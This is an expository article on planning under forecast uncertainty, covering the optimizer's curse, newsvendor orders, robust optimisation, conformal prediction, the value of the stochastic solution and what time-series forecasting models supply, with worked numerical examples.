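Underestimating the spread is never worse than ordering the mean, because the order still lies between the mean and the best order. Overestimating it is worse than ordering the mean only if the estimate exceeds about 69, or 2.3 times the true value. That factor is 2.1 if a missing unit costs $2 and 3.1 if it costs $9. It approaches 2 as the two costs become equal, because expected cost is roughly symmetrical near its minimum, and an order twice as far from the mean as the best order then costs about as much as ordering the mean.

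Sampling error alone rarely does this much damage. Even with five days of past demand, the sample standard deviation would exceed 69 in only about one in 4,000 samples. A wrong model is a bigger danger. A model with the wrong shape can lead to a worse order even when its mean and spread are right. Suppose demand has an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, and a missing unit costs $1.72. As an earlier example showed, the best order is the mean, which costs $100 a day on average. A seller who fits a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation (both 100) orders 134, which costs $105 a day on average.

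### The optimizer's curse

If cost is linear in the unknown quantity, errors in the forecast's spread and shape don't affect the decision, because the planner uses only the mean. But the planner can still make a bad decision by using the wrong kind of mean.

Suppose a company estimates the profits of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average zero over many repetitions. The chosen project's estimate is still too high on average, because the company is more likely to pick a project whose profit it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. If three projects are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of $1 million, the highest estimate overstates its project's profit by $0.85 million on average. The average overstatement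 is $0.56 million with two projects and $1.54 million with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen project's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true profit. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best project, and its true profit is no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true profit, is therefore at least as large as the best project's error, which averages zero.

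The curse weakens if one project is clearly better than the others, though less quickly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in the original simulation. With three projects whose true profits are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, even though the company picks the best project 73% of the time. Errors that the estimates share contribute less to the curse. If every estimate relies on the same oil price, for example, a wrong price raises or lowers them together and doesn't favor one project over the others.

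An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value. But when the company decides, it knows the estimate and not the true value, so it needs the average true value given the estimate. This average, which Bayesian statisticians call the *posterior mean*, is the mean of the predictive distribution and therefore the μ in the result for linear costs.

Suppose the true profits of projects like these are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation d, and that an estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation s. The posterior mean is

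m + w(V − m), where w = d²/(d² + s²).

The less precise the estimate, the closer the posterior mean is to m. If m is $10 million and d is $5 million, two projects might compare as follows.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | $16 million | $20 million |
| Standard deviation of its error | $3 million | $10 million |
| Weight on the estimate (w) | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Posterior mean | $14.4 million | $12.0 million |

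A company that compares the unbiased estimates chooses B and expects $20 million, but B will earn $12 million on average, less than the $14.4 million A would have earned. Choosing the higher posterior mean causes no new bias, because each posterior mean already accounts for everything the company used to choose. If both estimates were equally precise, the correction would leave their order unchanged, but it could still lower the chosen option's expected profit below what the company requires.

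*The best cause will disappoint you* shows both effects in a model of charities. The charities' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The weight w is therefore 0.8, and the top estimate is about 25% too high. If the model also includes speculative charities that are just as good on average but have errors four times as large, one of them has the top estimate 93% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would save almost twice as many lives as one who chose the top estimate from the whole group.

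The correction depends on m and d, which the company also has to estimate. Project A is better only if d is below about $11.3 million. If true profits vary more than that, a high estimate is more believable and the company should choose B. Hierarchical Bayesian methods estimate m and d from the whole set of options, and according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used one. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a related method reduced bias in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Without enough comparable cases, the company has to choose d by judgement. GiveWell, which recommends charities, multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because it doubts that the measured benefits would recur.

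### Portfolios built from estimated returns

An investor who spreads money over many shares has a similar problem, because the calculation puts the most money into the shares whose past returns were luckiest. Raymond Kan and Guofu Zhou calculated the resulting loss in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (2007).

An investor choosing among ten shares values a portfolio at its mean return above cash minus γ/2 times its variance, with γ = 3. The best mix of the shares has a Sharpe ratio (mean return above cash divided by standard deviation) of 0.6 a year. If the investor knew the true means, they would hold a portfolio with a mean return of 12% above cash and a standard deviation of 20%, which they would value at 12% − 1.5 × 0.04 = 6% a year.

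Now suppose the investor knows the variances and correlations but estimates the means from ten years of returns. The estimation errors average zero, so the extra holdings they cause earn nothing on average and the mean return is still 12%. But these holdings add risk. The average variance rises from 0.04 to 0.151, and the portfolio's value falls to −10.7%, so the investor would be better off in cash. With N shares, T years of data and a Sharpe ratio of S, the expected value is

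S²/(2γ) − N/(2γT).

The portfolio beats cash only if T exceeds N/S², which is 28 years here. Estimating the variances and correlations as well increases the loss.

One remedy is to keep the estimated mix but invest less in it. The best fraction is

S²/(S² + N/T),

or 26% in this case, which raises the portfolio's value to 1.6%. The fraction has the same form as the weight w for the projects, since S² measures real differences in returns and N/T measures the noise in the estimates. Kan and Zhou show that the investor can do better still by also holding the estimated minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of shares with the least risk. Its weights don't depend on the estimated means, so it avoids the worst of the errors. An investor who knew all the parameters would have no reason to hold it separately. Estimation error therefore changes the best mix of shares as well as the amount to invest.

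### Fitting the distribution or fitting the decision

A forecaster can fit a distribution to the data or, as in decision-focused learning, to the decisions that follow from it. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three methods:

- *Estimate-then-optimise* picks the distribution in a chosen family, such as the normal distributions, that makes the past data most probable. The planner then optimises over it.
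- *Integrated estimation-optimisation* picks the distribution in the same family whose decisions would have cost the least on the past data.
- *Sample average approximation* uses no family and minimises the average cost over the past data directly.

Suppose the seller knows that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 30 but doesn't know the mean, and has 50 days of data. Under the first method, the seller adds 25 to the sample average and loses about $0.42 a day compared with the best order. Under the third, the seller orders the 80% quantile of the 50 observations and loses about $0.86 a day. The third method loses more because the sample quantile depends mostly on the few observations near it, while the sample average uses all the data. With one product and one unknown parameter, the integrated method gives the same order as the sample quantile.

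If the seller wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 60, the ranking of the two methods reverses. Estimate-then-optimise leads to an order of about 150 and loses $11 a day, however much data the seller collects. The integrated method settles on a mean of about 75, which is wrong but offsets the error in the standard deviation, so the order is still about 125.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for smooth problems with plenty of data. If the family contains the true distribution, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret, measured here against the best decision under the true distribution, and sample average approximation has the highest. This ordering applies to the whole distribution of regret, not only its average, so estimate-then-optimise is also the least likely to produce large losses. If the family does not contain the true distribution, the order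 reverses, and the two methods that rely on the family still have regret even with unlimited data.

They tested this on a newsvendor with five products whose true demands all had a standard deviation of 1. The wrong model assumed standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and one unknown parameter set all five means. The integrated method did better than estimate-then-optimise, but worse than sample averaging because it could adjust only one number to correct five orders. The rankings already matched the theory with 10 to 50 observations. The ranking gradually reversed as the assumed standard deviations moved from right to wrong.

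But a forecaster seldom knows whether a family is correct, and none is exactly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the error in the model with the random error in the data, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations. Estimate-then-optimise is best when the model error is much smaller, and sample averaging is best when it is much larger. When the two errors are similar, no ranking holds in general, because sample averaging has the least bias, estimate-then-optimise has the least variance, and the integrated method is between them on both. In the paper's newsvendor simulations, the integrated method had the lowest regret in this case.

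For the one-product seller with 50 observations, estimate-then-optimise is better if the assumed standard deviation is within about 5 of the true 30. With 5,000 observations, the assumed value has to be within about 0.5. A rough model that is worth using when data are scarce can therefore lead to worse decisions when there are more data.

Lan and colleagues show that some model errors have almost no effect on the decision because adjusting the model's parameters makes up for them. For example, suppose a normal model with a fixed variance is fitted to data whose true distribution leans slightly to one side, in a way that closely resembles a shift in the mean. Adjusting the fitted mean makes up for the difference. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, find that the integrated method reduces the two largest components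 of regret when the model is wrong, while the traditional method can do better when the model is nearly right.

Elmachtoub and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that a correct family of distributions may need so many parameters that a simpler, wrong one gives better decisions with the data available. These results therefore don't mean that a forecaster should always look for a richer family.

The same choice arises with linear costs, where the planner needs only the mean. Liu gives the example of a driver choosing between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions, measured by x. The driver should switch roads at about x = 1. The straight line that best fits past costs puts the switch at x = 4, because the true relationship is curved. Another line predicts costs less accurately overall but puts the switch in the right place. The first line estimates the mean,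 but poorly where the decision depends on it.

Another option is to learn the expected cost of each decision directly, without learning a distribution. Hong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Contextual Decision Making*, compare this with learning a full distribution and sampling scenarios from it. They prove an upper bound on the regret of the sampling approach. The bound has two parts, one proportional to the error in the learned distribution and the other to 1/√m, where m is the number of scenarios. Generating more scenarios doesn't reduce the part that comes from error in the distribution.

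Learning the cost directly is a narrower task than learning the distribution, but it isn't always easier, because expected cost can change abruptly as conditions change, for instance where a penalty begins, while the distribution changes smoothly. One common approach averages past costs, giving more weight to days that resemble today. Hong and colleagues show that if the weights are never negative, the worst-case regret of this approach cannot shrink faster than n^(−4/(d + 4)), where n is the number of past observations and d is the number of features describing the day. With twelve features, halving that limit takes 16 times as much data. They find that neither learning the cost nor learning the distribution is always better, but a company that makes many different decisions about the same unknown quantity has an extra reason to learn the distribution, because it can use the same distribution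 for all of them.

### Planning for the worst distribution

*Distributionally robust optimisation* replaces the single forecast distribution with a set of distributions. For each possible decision, the planner finds the highest expected cost under any distribution in the set, then chooses the decision for which this cost is lowest. If the true distribution is in the set, the true expected cost of that decision cannot exceed the highest expected cost found for it.

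Herbert Scarf solved an early case in 1958, for a newsvendor who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. The robust order is

μ + (σ/2) × (√(b/h) − √(h/b)),

and its expected cost is at most σ√(bh), whatever the shape of the distribution. With μ = 100, σ = 30 and h = $1, three ways of ordering compare as follows.

| Shortage cost | Basis of the order | Order | Expected cost if demand is normal | Highest possible expected cost |
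|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Mean | 100.0 | $59.8 | $75.0 |
| $4 | Normal distribution | 125.2 | $42.0 | $60.2 |
| $4 | Robust | 122.5 | $42.2 | $60.0 |
| $99 | Mean | 100.0 | $1,197 | $1,500 |
| $99 | Normal distribution | 169.8 | $80 | $378 |
| $99 | Robust | 247.7 | $148 | $298 |

At $4, the robust order adds almost no cost if demand is normal, but it also adds almost no protection. At $99, it lowers the highest possible cost by a fifth and raises the cost under normal demand by 85%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how plausible the worst distribution is. Here, that distribution has a demand of about 398 on 1% of days and about 97 on the rest. A seller who has good reason to rule it out should use a smaller set of distributions.

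Another popular set contains every distribution within a given *Wasserstein distance* of the past data. In its simplest version, this is the average distance one would have to move the observations to turn one distribution into the other. If a missing unit costs $4 and demand has no upper limit, allowing a distance of 5 units raises the worst expected cost of every order by $20. Because the increase is the same for every order, the robust order is the same as the ordinary one, and the seller budgets for a higher cost without being better protected against a wrong forecast.

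Liu criticises standard distances for a related reason. If a road gets much more expensive in conditions where drivers already avoid it, the distribution of costs changes a lot without changing the best decision. A set based on distance may therefore guard against harmless errors and miss small ones that would change the decision.

There is also a statistical argument against robustness. Elmachtoub, Henry Lam and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Lam argues that ordinary sample averaging is better than slightly robust versions of it when data are plentiful. His argument assumes that the future resembles the past. The case for robustness is stronger when data are few, conditions are changing, or a bad decision could be ruinous.

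The Puerto Rico test by Cai and colleagues (2026) used entropic value-at-risk, a risk measure equivalent to the highest average loss over all distributions within a certain distance of the forecast, measured by relative entropy. With this measure, the schedule that followed the whole course of repairs cost 30% less in total than the plug-in schedule. But the schedule that treated each hour separately still broke a battery limit about three times as often as allowed, because extra caution about each hour did not make up for ignoring the links between hours.

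### Conformal prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's forecast into a range that contains the outcome with a chosen probability. It needs past forecasts for cases that were not used to fit the model. Suppose there are 99 of these and the target is 90%. The forecaster ranks the 99 errors by size, ignoring their direction, and takes the 90th smallest. The range for the next outcome is the new forecast plus or minus that amount.

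If tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the model being right or on the errors having a particular distribution. A poor model just gives a wide range. But the past and future errors have to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. A lasting change in customers' habits would break that condition.

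The guarantee concerns how often the range contains the outcome, and says nothing about the cost of a decision. A planner might use the range by choosing the order whose highest cost within it is lowest. For the seller with a shortage cost of $4, that order is four fifths of the way from the bottom of the range to the top. With plenty of data and normal demand, the results would be close to these:

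| Coverage | Range | Order | Highest cost within the range | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62–138 | 123.1 | $62 | $42.1 |
| 90% | 51–149 | 129.6 | $79 | $42.4 |
| 99% | 23–177 | 146.4 | $124 | $50.3 |
| 99.9% | 1–199 | 159.2 | $158 | $60.6 |

All four ranges are correct, but the widest leads to a slightly higher expected cost than the $59.8 from ordering the mean. A seller who wants the lowest expected cost would do better to keep the signs of the 99 past errors and add the 80th smallest to the forecast. That order has an 80% chance of covering demand, as the newsvendor rule requires.

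Coverage is more directly useful when the planner has to respect a limit. Balaraman and colleagues (2026) tested conformal margins on power lines, and the margins kept every line within its limit in 131 of 132 cases, though largely because the lines had capacity to spare. Even if each line has a 90% guarantee, the chance that all of them stay within their limits together can be lower than 90%. The 90% is also an average over all days, so a range can be too wide on calm days and too narrow on unsettled ones, like the town's fixed margin. Forecasters can reduce this problem by dividing each past error by the spread the model predicted for that day. The range then widens and narrows with the predicted spread, but how well this works again depends on the model.

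## How much is lost by ignoring uncertainty, and what a forecaster should supply

A company that already plans with average forecasts has to decide whether a better method is worth the trouble. If it keeps the same forecaster but starts optimising over the whole predictive distribution, its expected saving is the *value of the stochastic solution* (VSS):

VSS = E[f(x₀, ξ)] − min over x of E[f(x, ξ)],

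where x₀ is the plug-in decision. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution*, studied this measure as an alternative to an older one, the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI):

EVPI = min over x of E[f(x, ξ)] − E[min over x of f(x, ξ)].

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average amount that a planner who already uses the full distribution would save by learning ξ before deciding. A company should therefore pay no more than the value of the stochastic solution (VSS) for better planning, and no more than the EVPI for better forecasts.

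### A farmer's choice of crops

In a standard textbook example, a farmer has 500 acres to divide among wheat, corn and sugar beet. The farmer's cattle need 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn, and either grain costs 40% more to buy than it sells for. The first 6,000 tons of beet sell for $36 a ton and the rest for only $10. Good, average and bad years are equally likely. All yields are 20% above average in a good year and 20% below average in a bad year.

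| Plan | Wheat, corn, beet (acres) | Good year | Average year | Bad year | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 120, 80, 300 | $148,000 | $118,600 | $55,120 | $107,240 |
| Full distribution | 170, 80, 250 | $167,000 | $109,350 | $48,820 | $108,390 |
| Yields known before planting | Different each year | $167,667 | $118,600 | $59,950 | $115,406 |

The VSS is $1,150 and the EVPI is $7,016. The plug-in plan grows exactly 6,000 tons of beet in an average year, so in a good year it produces another 1,200 tons that sell for only $10 a ton. The full-distribution plan avoids this by planting less beet. It earns less than the plug-in plan in two years out of three, but the extra $19,000 in a good year more than makes up for that.

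The EVPI can be large even when the VSS is small. If each unit short or left over costs $1 and daily demand is normal with a standard deviation of 30 units, ordering the mean is best, so the VSS is zero. Knowing demand in advance would still save $23.90 a day on average.

The VSS can also be positive when a perfect forecast would be worth nothing. Suppose one kind of seed earns $50 an acre in any weather, and another earns $80 with moderate rain but nothing in a very wet or very dry year. If every year is either very wet or very dry, with equal probability, mean rainfall is moderate, so the plug-in decision is to plant the second seed, which earns nothing. The VSS is $50 an acre, because planting the first seed would earn that much. A perfect rainfall forecast would be worth nothing to a farmer who already plants the first seed, because it is best in both kinds of year.

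Computing the VSS exactly requires finding the full-distribution decision, which a company may want to avoid. Birge's bounds require solving only smaller problems with two scenarios each. Each problem pairs a reference scenario, which keeps its own probability, with another scenario that takes all the remaining probability. For the farmer, pairing the average year with a good year gives a best expected profit of $147,783, and pairing it with a bad year gives $77,033. The average of the two, $112,408, is an upper bound on the best expected profit in the full problem. A better plan can therefore add at most $5,168 to the $107,240 that the plug-in plan earns.

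### How the loss changes with σ

In a smooth problem with an interior solution, the plug-in decision misses the best one by about ½σ²f_xξξ/f_xx, as the earlier approximation showed. Near its lowest point, expected cost is shaped like a bowl, so missing that point by a distance d costs about ½f_xx·d². Combining the two gives

VSS ≈ σ⁴f_xξξ² / (8f_xx).

A planner who knew ξ would move x by about −(f_xξ/f_xx)(ξ − μ). By the same bowl rule, this saves on average

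EVPI ≈ σ²f_xξ² / (2f_xx).

Halving σ therefore cuts the EVPI to about a quarter and the VSS to about a sixteenth. In a smooth problem where uncertainty is modest and the best decision depends on ξ, there is usually more to gain from better forecasts than from planning that accounts for uncertainty. In Brainard's policy example, the exact VSS is 100σ⁴/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's effect. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the VSS from 5 to 0.37 and the EVPI from 20 to 5.9.

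Messerer and colleagues also found this σ⁴ rate for repeated re-solving. Guarantees that allow for sharp bends in the cost are weaker. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) proves an upper bound on the loss of controllers that treat a noisy measurement as the true state of the system. The bound grows in proportion to the largest possible measurement error.

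In the newsvendor problem, the loss from ordering the mean demand grows in proportion to σ. The curvature of expected cost is (b + h) times the probability density of demand at the order quantity. Halving σ doubles that density and halves the distance between the mean and the best order. The loss scales with the curvature times the square of that distance, so it falls by half.

Other problems behave differently. The table covers five earlier examples, each with the forecast's standard deviation at its original value and at half that value.

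| Problem | VSS at original σ | VSS at half of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared miss | 0 | 0 |
| Brainard's policy (σ = 0.5) | 5 | 0.37 |
| Newsvendor, $4 per missing unit and $1 per surplus unit (σ = 30) | $17.80 | $8.90 |
| Depot with $500 morning vans | $25 | $0 |
| Stock at $1 a unit, with a fixed $200 penalty for running out (σ = 30) | $42 | $66 |

The depot's loss disappears because two vans remain the best booking as long as the chance of needing three is at most 20%.

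In the last row, the loss from ignoring uncertainty grows as the forecast gets narrower. A seller who stocks the mean runs out half the time and pays an average of $100 in penalties, whatever σ is. As σ shrinks, the seller needs fewer extra units to avoid most of those penalties. When σ is 1, about 3 are enough, so ignoring uncertainty loses about $97 even though the forecast is almost perfect. The same happens with any hard limit that the plug-in plan meets exactly at the mean.

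### Measured losses

Published losses range from nothing to more than a tenth of total cost. Losses are near the bottom of that range when choosing which switches to open and close in a local power grid, which determines the power's route and how much of it the wires waste. *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty* (2026) compares plug-in and full-distribution choices on 12 networks, and the two were identical in seven. In the ten networks where the solver proved both solutions optimal, the difference in wasted power was at most 0.0017%.

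*Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali* (2026) likewise found no detectable benefit for a hydropower reservoir. The policy that allowed for uncertain inflows cost $7.60 a year more than the one based on mean inflows, out of about $334,700, a difference well within sampling error. The study suggests two explanations: the mean may be good enough for this reservoir, or the scenarios may not include the rare, long droughts in which allowing for uncertainty would help. Only the first would justify using the mean. The study also reports, with caution, a 9.58% gain for a much larger reservoir that can hold six months of average inflow.

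Deciding a day ahead which power plants to start is a larger commitment. *The Value of Stochastic Programming in Day-Ahead and Intraday Generation Unit Commitment* (2015) simulated two years of scheduling on a model of the British system. Using scenarios in day-ahead planning saved 0.3% of generation costs compared with the best deterministic method, and using them in planning during the day saved less. The method was worthwhile only if the scenarios matched the statistical properties of the wind forecast errors.

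An airline choosing its fleet makes a commitment that lasts years. In *The Value of Stochastic Modeling in Two-Stage Stochastic Programs with Cost Uncertainty*, Delage, Arroyo and Ye (2014) studied this problem and calculated an upper bound on what a stochastic model could add, without needing to know the right distribution. The bound was at most 7% of expected profit in three cases, and they present this as an argument against building such a model. An airline might still consider a 7% gain worth pursuing, but because this is an upper bound, the true gain could be much smaller.

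Their result applies when only the coefficients of the objective, such as prices, are uncertain. Recourse cost is then concave in those coefficients, so by Jensen's inequality the expected cost of any decision is at most its cost at the mean. The worst distribution with a given mean is therefore the one with no uncertainty, and the plug-in decision minimises the cost under that distribution. A planner who trusts only the mean of the distribution therefore has a good reason to use the plug-in decision.

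Losses can be much larger when requirements are uncertain and shortages are expensive. In *Power System Transition Planning* (2025), the plan based on expected values cost $15.73 billion in total, compared with $13.56 billion for the plan based on the full distribution. Most of the $2.17 billion difference came from operating costs and penalties for cutting off customers or wasting power, so it depends heavily on the size of those penalties. The expected-value plan also did much worse in 10,000 further simulations based on past demand, which suggests that the full-distribution plan's advantage was not just a result of the scenarios used for planning.

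When decisions are made in sequence, the measured loss also depends on how much the plug-in planner is allowed to revise. *The value of information in multi-stage linear stochastic programming* (Maggioni, Allevi and Bertocchi, 2011) defines a separate VSS for each stage, with the plug-in decisions fixed up to that stage. Fixing too many of them can leave no plan that satisfies the constraints. *A Dynamic Strategic Plan for Transition to Campus-Scale Clean Electricity* (2025) gives an example in which a campus energy plan based on average technological progress exceeded its budget and left demand unmet when progress was slower.

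In practice, campus planners would revise their plan if solar panel prices did not fall as far as they had hoped. Maggioni and colleagues therefore also define a rolling version, in which the planner updates the average forecast and re-solves at each stage. For a company that already re-plans regularly, this is the version that measures what a stochastic model would add.

### What a poor plan can still teach

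A company may find that its plug-in plan is bad but be unable to solve the full problem. *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming* (Maggioni and Wallace, 2012) examines what such a company could still use from the plan. One test keeps the plan's choice of activities and re-optimises only the amounts. Another treats the plan's amounts as minimums and lets the full model add to them.

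They applied both to an Italian cement producer that must book trucks before it knows demand or how much its plants can supply. The plug-in plan booked 736 trucks from two suppliers at a predicted cost of €294,898, but its expected cost was €495,788. The best plan booked 1,080 trucks from three suppliers and cost €438,304. Keeping the original two suppliers but changing the number of trucks cut the cost to €462,214, which recovered more than half of the loss. Treating the original bookings as minimums recovered all of it.

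The results were reversed at Dakota. The plug-in plan was right to make desks and tables but no chairs, so keeping that choice and re-optimising the amounts gave the best plan. Using the plug-in amounts as minimums recovered none of the loss, because they were too high for both products.

In a third case, a power company had eight generators running and had to decide which to shut down. Mean demand for the next period was 300 megawatts, but demand was between 520 and 650 in eight of the 20 scenarios and between 41 and 180 in the other twelve. The plug-in plan kept four generators running, all of the cheaper type, and the company then had to restart others whenever demand was high. The best plan kept seven running and reduced expected cost from €127,878 to €115,478. Re-optimising using only the cheaper type, as the plug-in plan had, gained nothing. The best plan kept at least as many generators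 of each type as the plug-in plan, so the plug-in numbers were correct as lower limits.

Neither test is reliable alone, since each recovered everything in some cases and nothing in another. The cases also can't show how large losses usually are, because Maggioni and Wallace deliberately studied problems with a large VSS. In a fourth case, about a wireless network, they changed a cost because the original figures gave a VSS of zero. They warn that changing a single number can alter the VSS drastically, so a company should measure its own loss instead of borrowing a percentage from a similar problem.

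### Checking an existing system

Such a check doesn't require rebuilding the system:

1. Write down the cost and the limits as functions of x and ξ, and note which decisions come before which news.
2. Check whether the cost is linear in ξ, whether it depends on how several unknowns move together, whether ξ appears in any limit, whether bad outcomes count for more than their probability, and whether later decisions can respond to news. If the cost is linear and none of the other complications is present, keep the mean.
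3. Hold the plug-in decision fixed and calculate its cost in each scenario, including the cheapest corrective action. For a smooth problem, the marginal-cost test at this point shows whether the decision should move and in which direction.
4. Re-optimise over a few dozen scenarios, then repeat with a different few dozen to see whether the decision settles down.
5. Compare the two decisions on past data that played no part in fitting the forecast or building the scenarios.

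A few dozen scenarios are too few if a rare event dominates the cost. A random set of thirty scenarios will miss a one-in-a-hundred event 74% of the time, so the planner should add such events deliberately, with their proper probabilities. If the answer changes with the assumed distribution, more scenarios from the same model won't help, but robust methods may.

Suppose a caterer cooks x school lunches each morning using a forecast of attendance, ξ. Each meal costs $3 to cook, and leftovers are worthless. If there are too few meals, the caterer buys packed lunches for $12 each. The total cost in dollars is 3x + 12 × max(ξ − x, 0), which bends where attendance equals the number of meals cooked. Attendance is the only unknown, no limit depends on it, and the only later decision is buying packed lunches. Because the caterer does this every school day, one unlucky day matters little, and expected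 cost is a sensible objective.

Today's forecast is 200 pupils. On the last 40 days, attendance differed from the forecast by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, on eight days each. Adding these errors to 200 gives 40 scenarios for today's attendance.

| Meals cooked | Expected cost over the 40 scenarios |
|---|---|
| 200 (plug-in) | $672 |
| 210 | $654 |
| 220 | $660 |
| Attendance known in advance | $600 |

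The plug-in model predicts a cost of $600, which is $72 below the expected cost of its plan (the Jensen gap). Cooking a different number of meals would save only $18 of that. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is $54, so the caterer might gain more by asking parents to report absences the evening before.

The caterer then tries both rules on 100 other days. Cooking ten more meals than the forecast costs an extra $30 if attendance doesn't exceed the forecast and saves $90 if attendance is at least ten above it. Attendance was at least ten above the forecast on 37 days and didn't exceed it on the other 63. The new rule saved an average of $14.40 a day, with a standard error of about $5.80. This is less than the $18 saving in the planning scenarios, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse.

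The two rules should be compared day by day, as here, because both face the same attendance and most of the variation in cost cancels out. This comparison also uses the same forecast for both rules. Ranking different forecasts by the money they earn is less reliable, as the battery-trading studies showed.

At $14.40 a day, the change is worth about $2,700 over 190 school days. It needs no new software, since the caterer can cook ten meals more than the forecast. If errors are larger on some days than others, a forecaster who supplies the 75% quantile for each day could do better than this fixed margin.

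### The least forecast that is enough

The caterer needs one quantile. The table lists what other problems require, assuming the forecaster reports standard quantities rather than a number tailored to one decision.

| Problem | Least output that suffices |
|---|---|
| Cost linear in the unknown or equal to a squared miss, fixed limits, no aversion to risk | Mean |
| Expected cost that contains the square of an unknown or a product of two | Means, variances and covariances |
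| Weighted sum of jointly normal quantities, with a chance constraint or a CVaR objective | Means and covariance matrix |
| One order with constant costs per missing and surplus unit | One quantile |
| One limit, where the decision doesn't affect the forecast error | Mean and one quantile of that error |
| One product with several recourse prices, or several products that share only a budget or storeroom | Separate distribution for each product |
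| Storage, substitution between products, joint limits, or CVaR of a sum without normality | Joint scenarios |
| Decisions that respond to later news | Joint scenarios that show what the planner will know at each stage |

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues point out in *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) that a forecaster can calculate quantiles or averages from joint scenarios, such as possible courses of wind output over the next 24 hours, without further assumptions. They also note that constructing joint scenarios from quantiles for separate hours requires assuming how the hours are related. A forecaster who serves many users should therefore supply joint scenarios if possible.

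The forecaster should also supply the mean as a separate figure alongside the scenarios. The average of 32 independent scenarios typically misses the true mean by about 18% of σ. If the forecaster already has a better estimate of the mean, a user with a linear cost who averages the scenarios instead adds unnecessary error.

### What current forecasting models supply

Many companies now use *time-series foundation models*, neural networks trained on so many kinds of data that they can forecast a new series without retraining. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed these models in 2025 and found that two thirds produced only single values or a fitted distribution for each period separately. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading models, including Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3 and Toto-2.0, now produce separate quantiles for each period. The original Chronos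 model generated joint scenarios, but its developers switched to quantiles because they were faster to compute and more accurate.

Separate quantiles are enough for the caterer if the model covers the level the caterer needs. A model trained on quantiles from 10% to 90% can't reliably predict the 99% quantile, which a seller needs if a missing unit costs 99 times as much as a surplus one.

Separate quantiles for each period are not enough when a decision depends on several periods together. Suppose a wind farm has a 10% chance of calm in each of the next 24 hours. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one calm hour is 92%, and the chance that all 24 are calm is practically zero. If the hours are always either all calm or all windy, both chances are 10%. An operator deciding whether to keep a backup generator ready for a whole calm day needs to know which case is closer to the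 truth, but the hourly quantiles are the same in both.

Adding up quantiles causes a similar error. If a shop's daily demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, adding seven daily 80% quantiles gives a weekly order of 877 units. If the days are independent, the 80% quantile of the weekly total is only 767, and the larger order would cover demand in almost 99% of weeks. The shop can safely add up the daily means to get the weekly mean.

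Forecasters can fill the gap by assuming how the periods are related. One method draws values from each period's distribution separately, then rearranges them to match the rankings in an existing set of scenarios. If the seventh existing scenario has the strongest wind at noon and the second strongest at one o'clock, the seventh new scenario gets the highest value drawn for noon and the second highest drawn for one o'clock. This method suits wind power because weather services publish sets of simulations, each describing a complete possible future. But any mistakes in how the existing scenarios link the hours carry over to the new ones.

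Yao and colleagues' model, PathFM, generates joint scenarios directly. Its smaller version produced 32 of them in 52 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, so speed is no longer a strong reason to settle for quantiles. They also built a benchmark that scores forecasts of quantities such as totals, peaks and the time when a series first crosses a threshold. The larger version of PathFM came first with 0.546, but TimesFM-3 scored 0.545 after they linked its quantiles using the correlation between successive past values. The difference was not statistically significant, and TimesFM-3 was more accurate for individual periods.

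A company with a good quantile model can therefore try adding a simple correlation before it replaces the model. PathFM's largest advantage came when only 64 past values were available, too few to estimate the correlation well. The benchmark scores forecasts, not decisions. A planner who minimises the 95% CVaR would need more than 32 scenarios, since the worst 5% would be only one or two of them.

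A company that buys forecasts should ask its supplier whether the central figure is a mean, a median or a value converted back from a logarithm. It should also ask whether scenarios with the same number, such as the seventh at noon and the seventh at one o'clock, belong to the same possible future, and whether this also holds across sites. The forecast file may not make these things clear.

### Computing time and explanation

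Each scenario adds its own set of corrective actions to the optimisation problem, so a hundred scenarios make that part of the problem a hundred times larger. Linear programs often remain manageable, but yes-or-no decisions, such as which power plants to start, can make the solving time grow much faster. *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026) notes that commercial solvers may be unable to solve day-ahead scheduling problems with many scenarios in the time the market allows.

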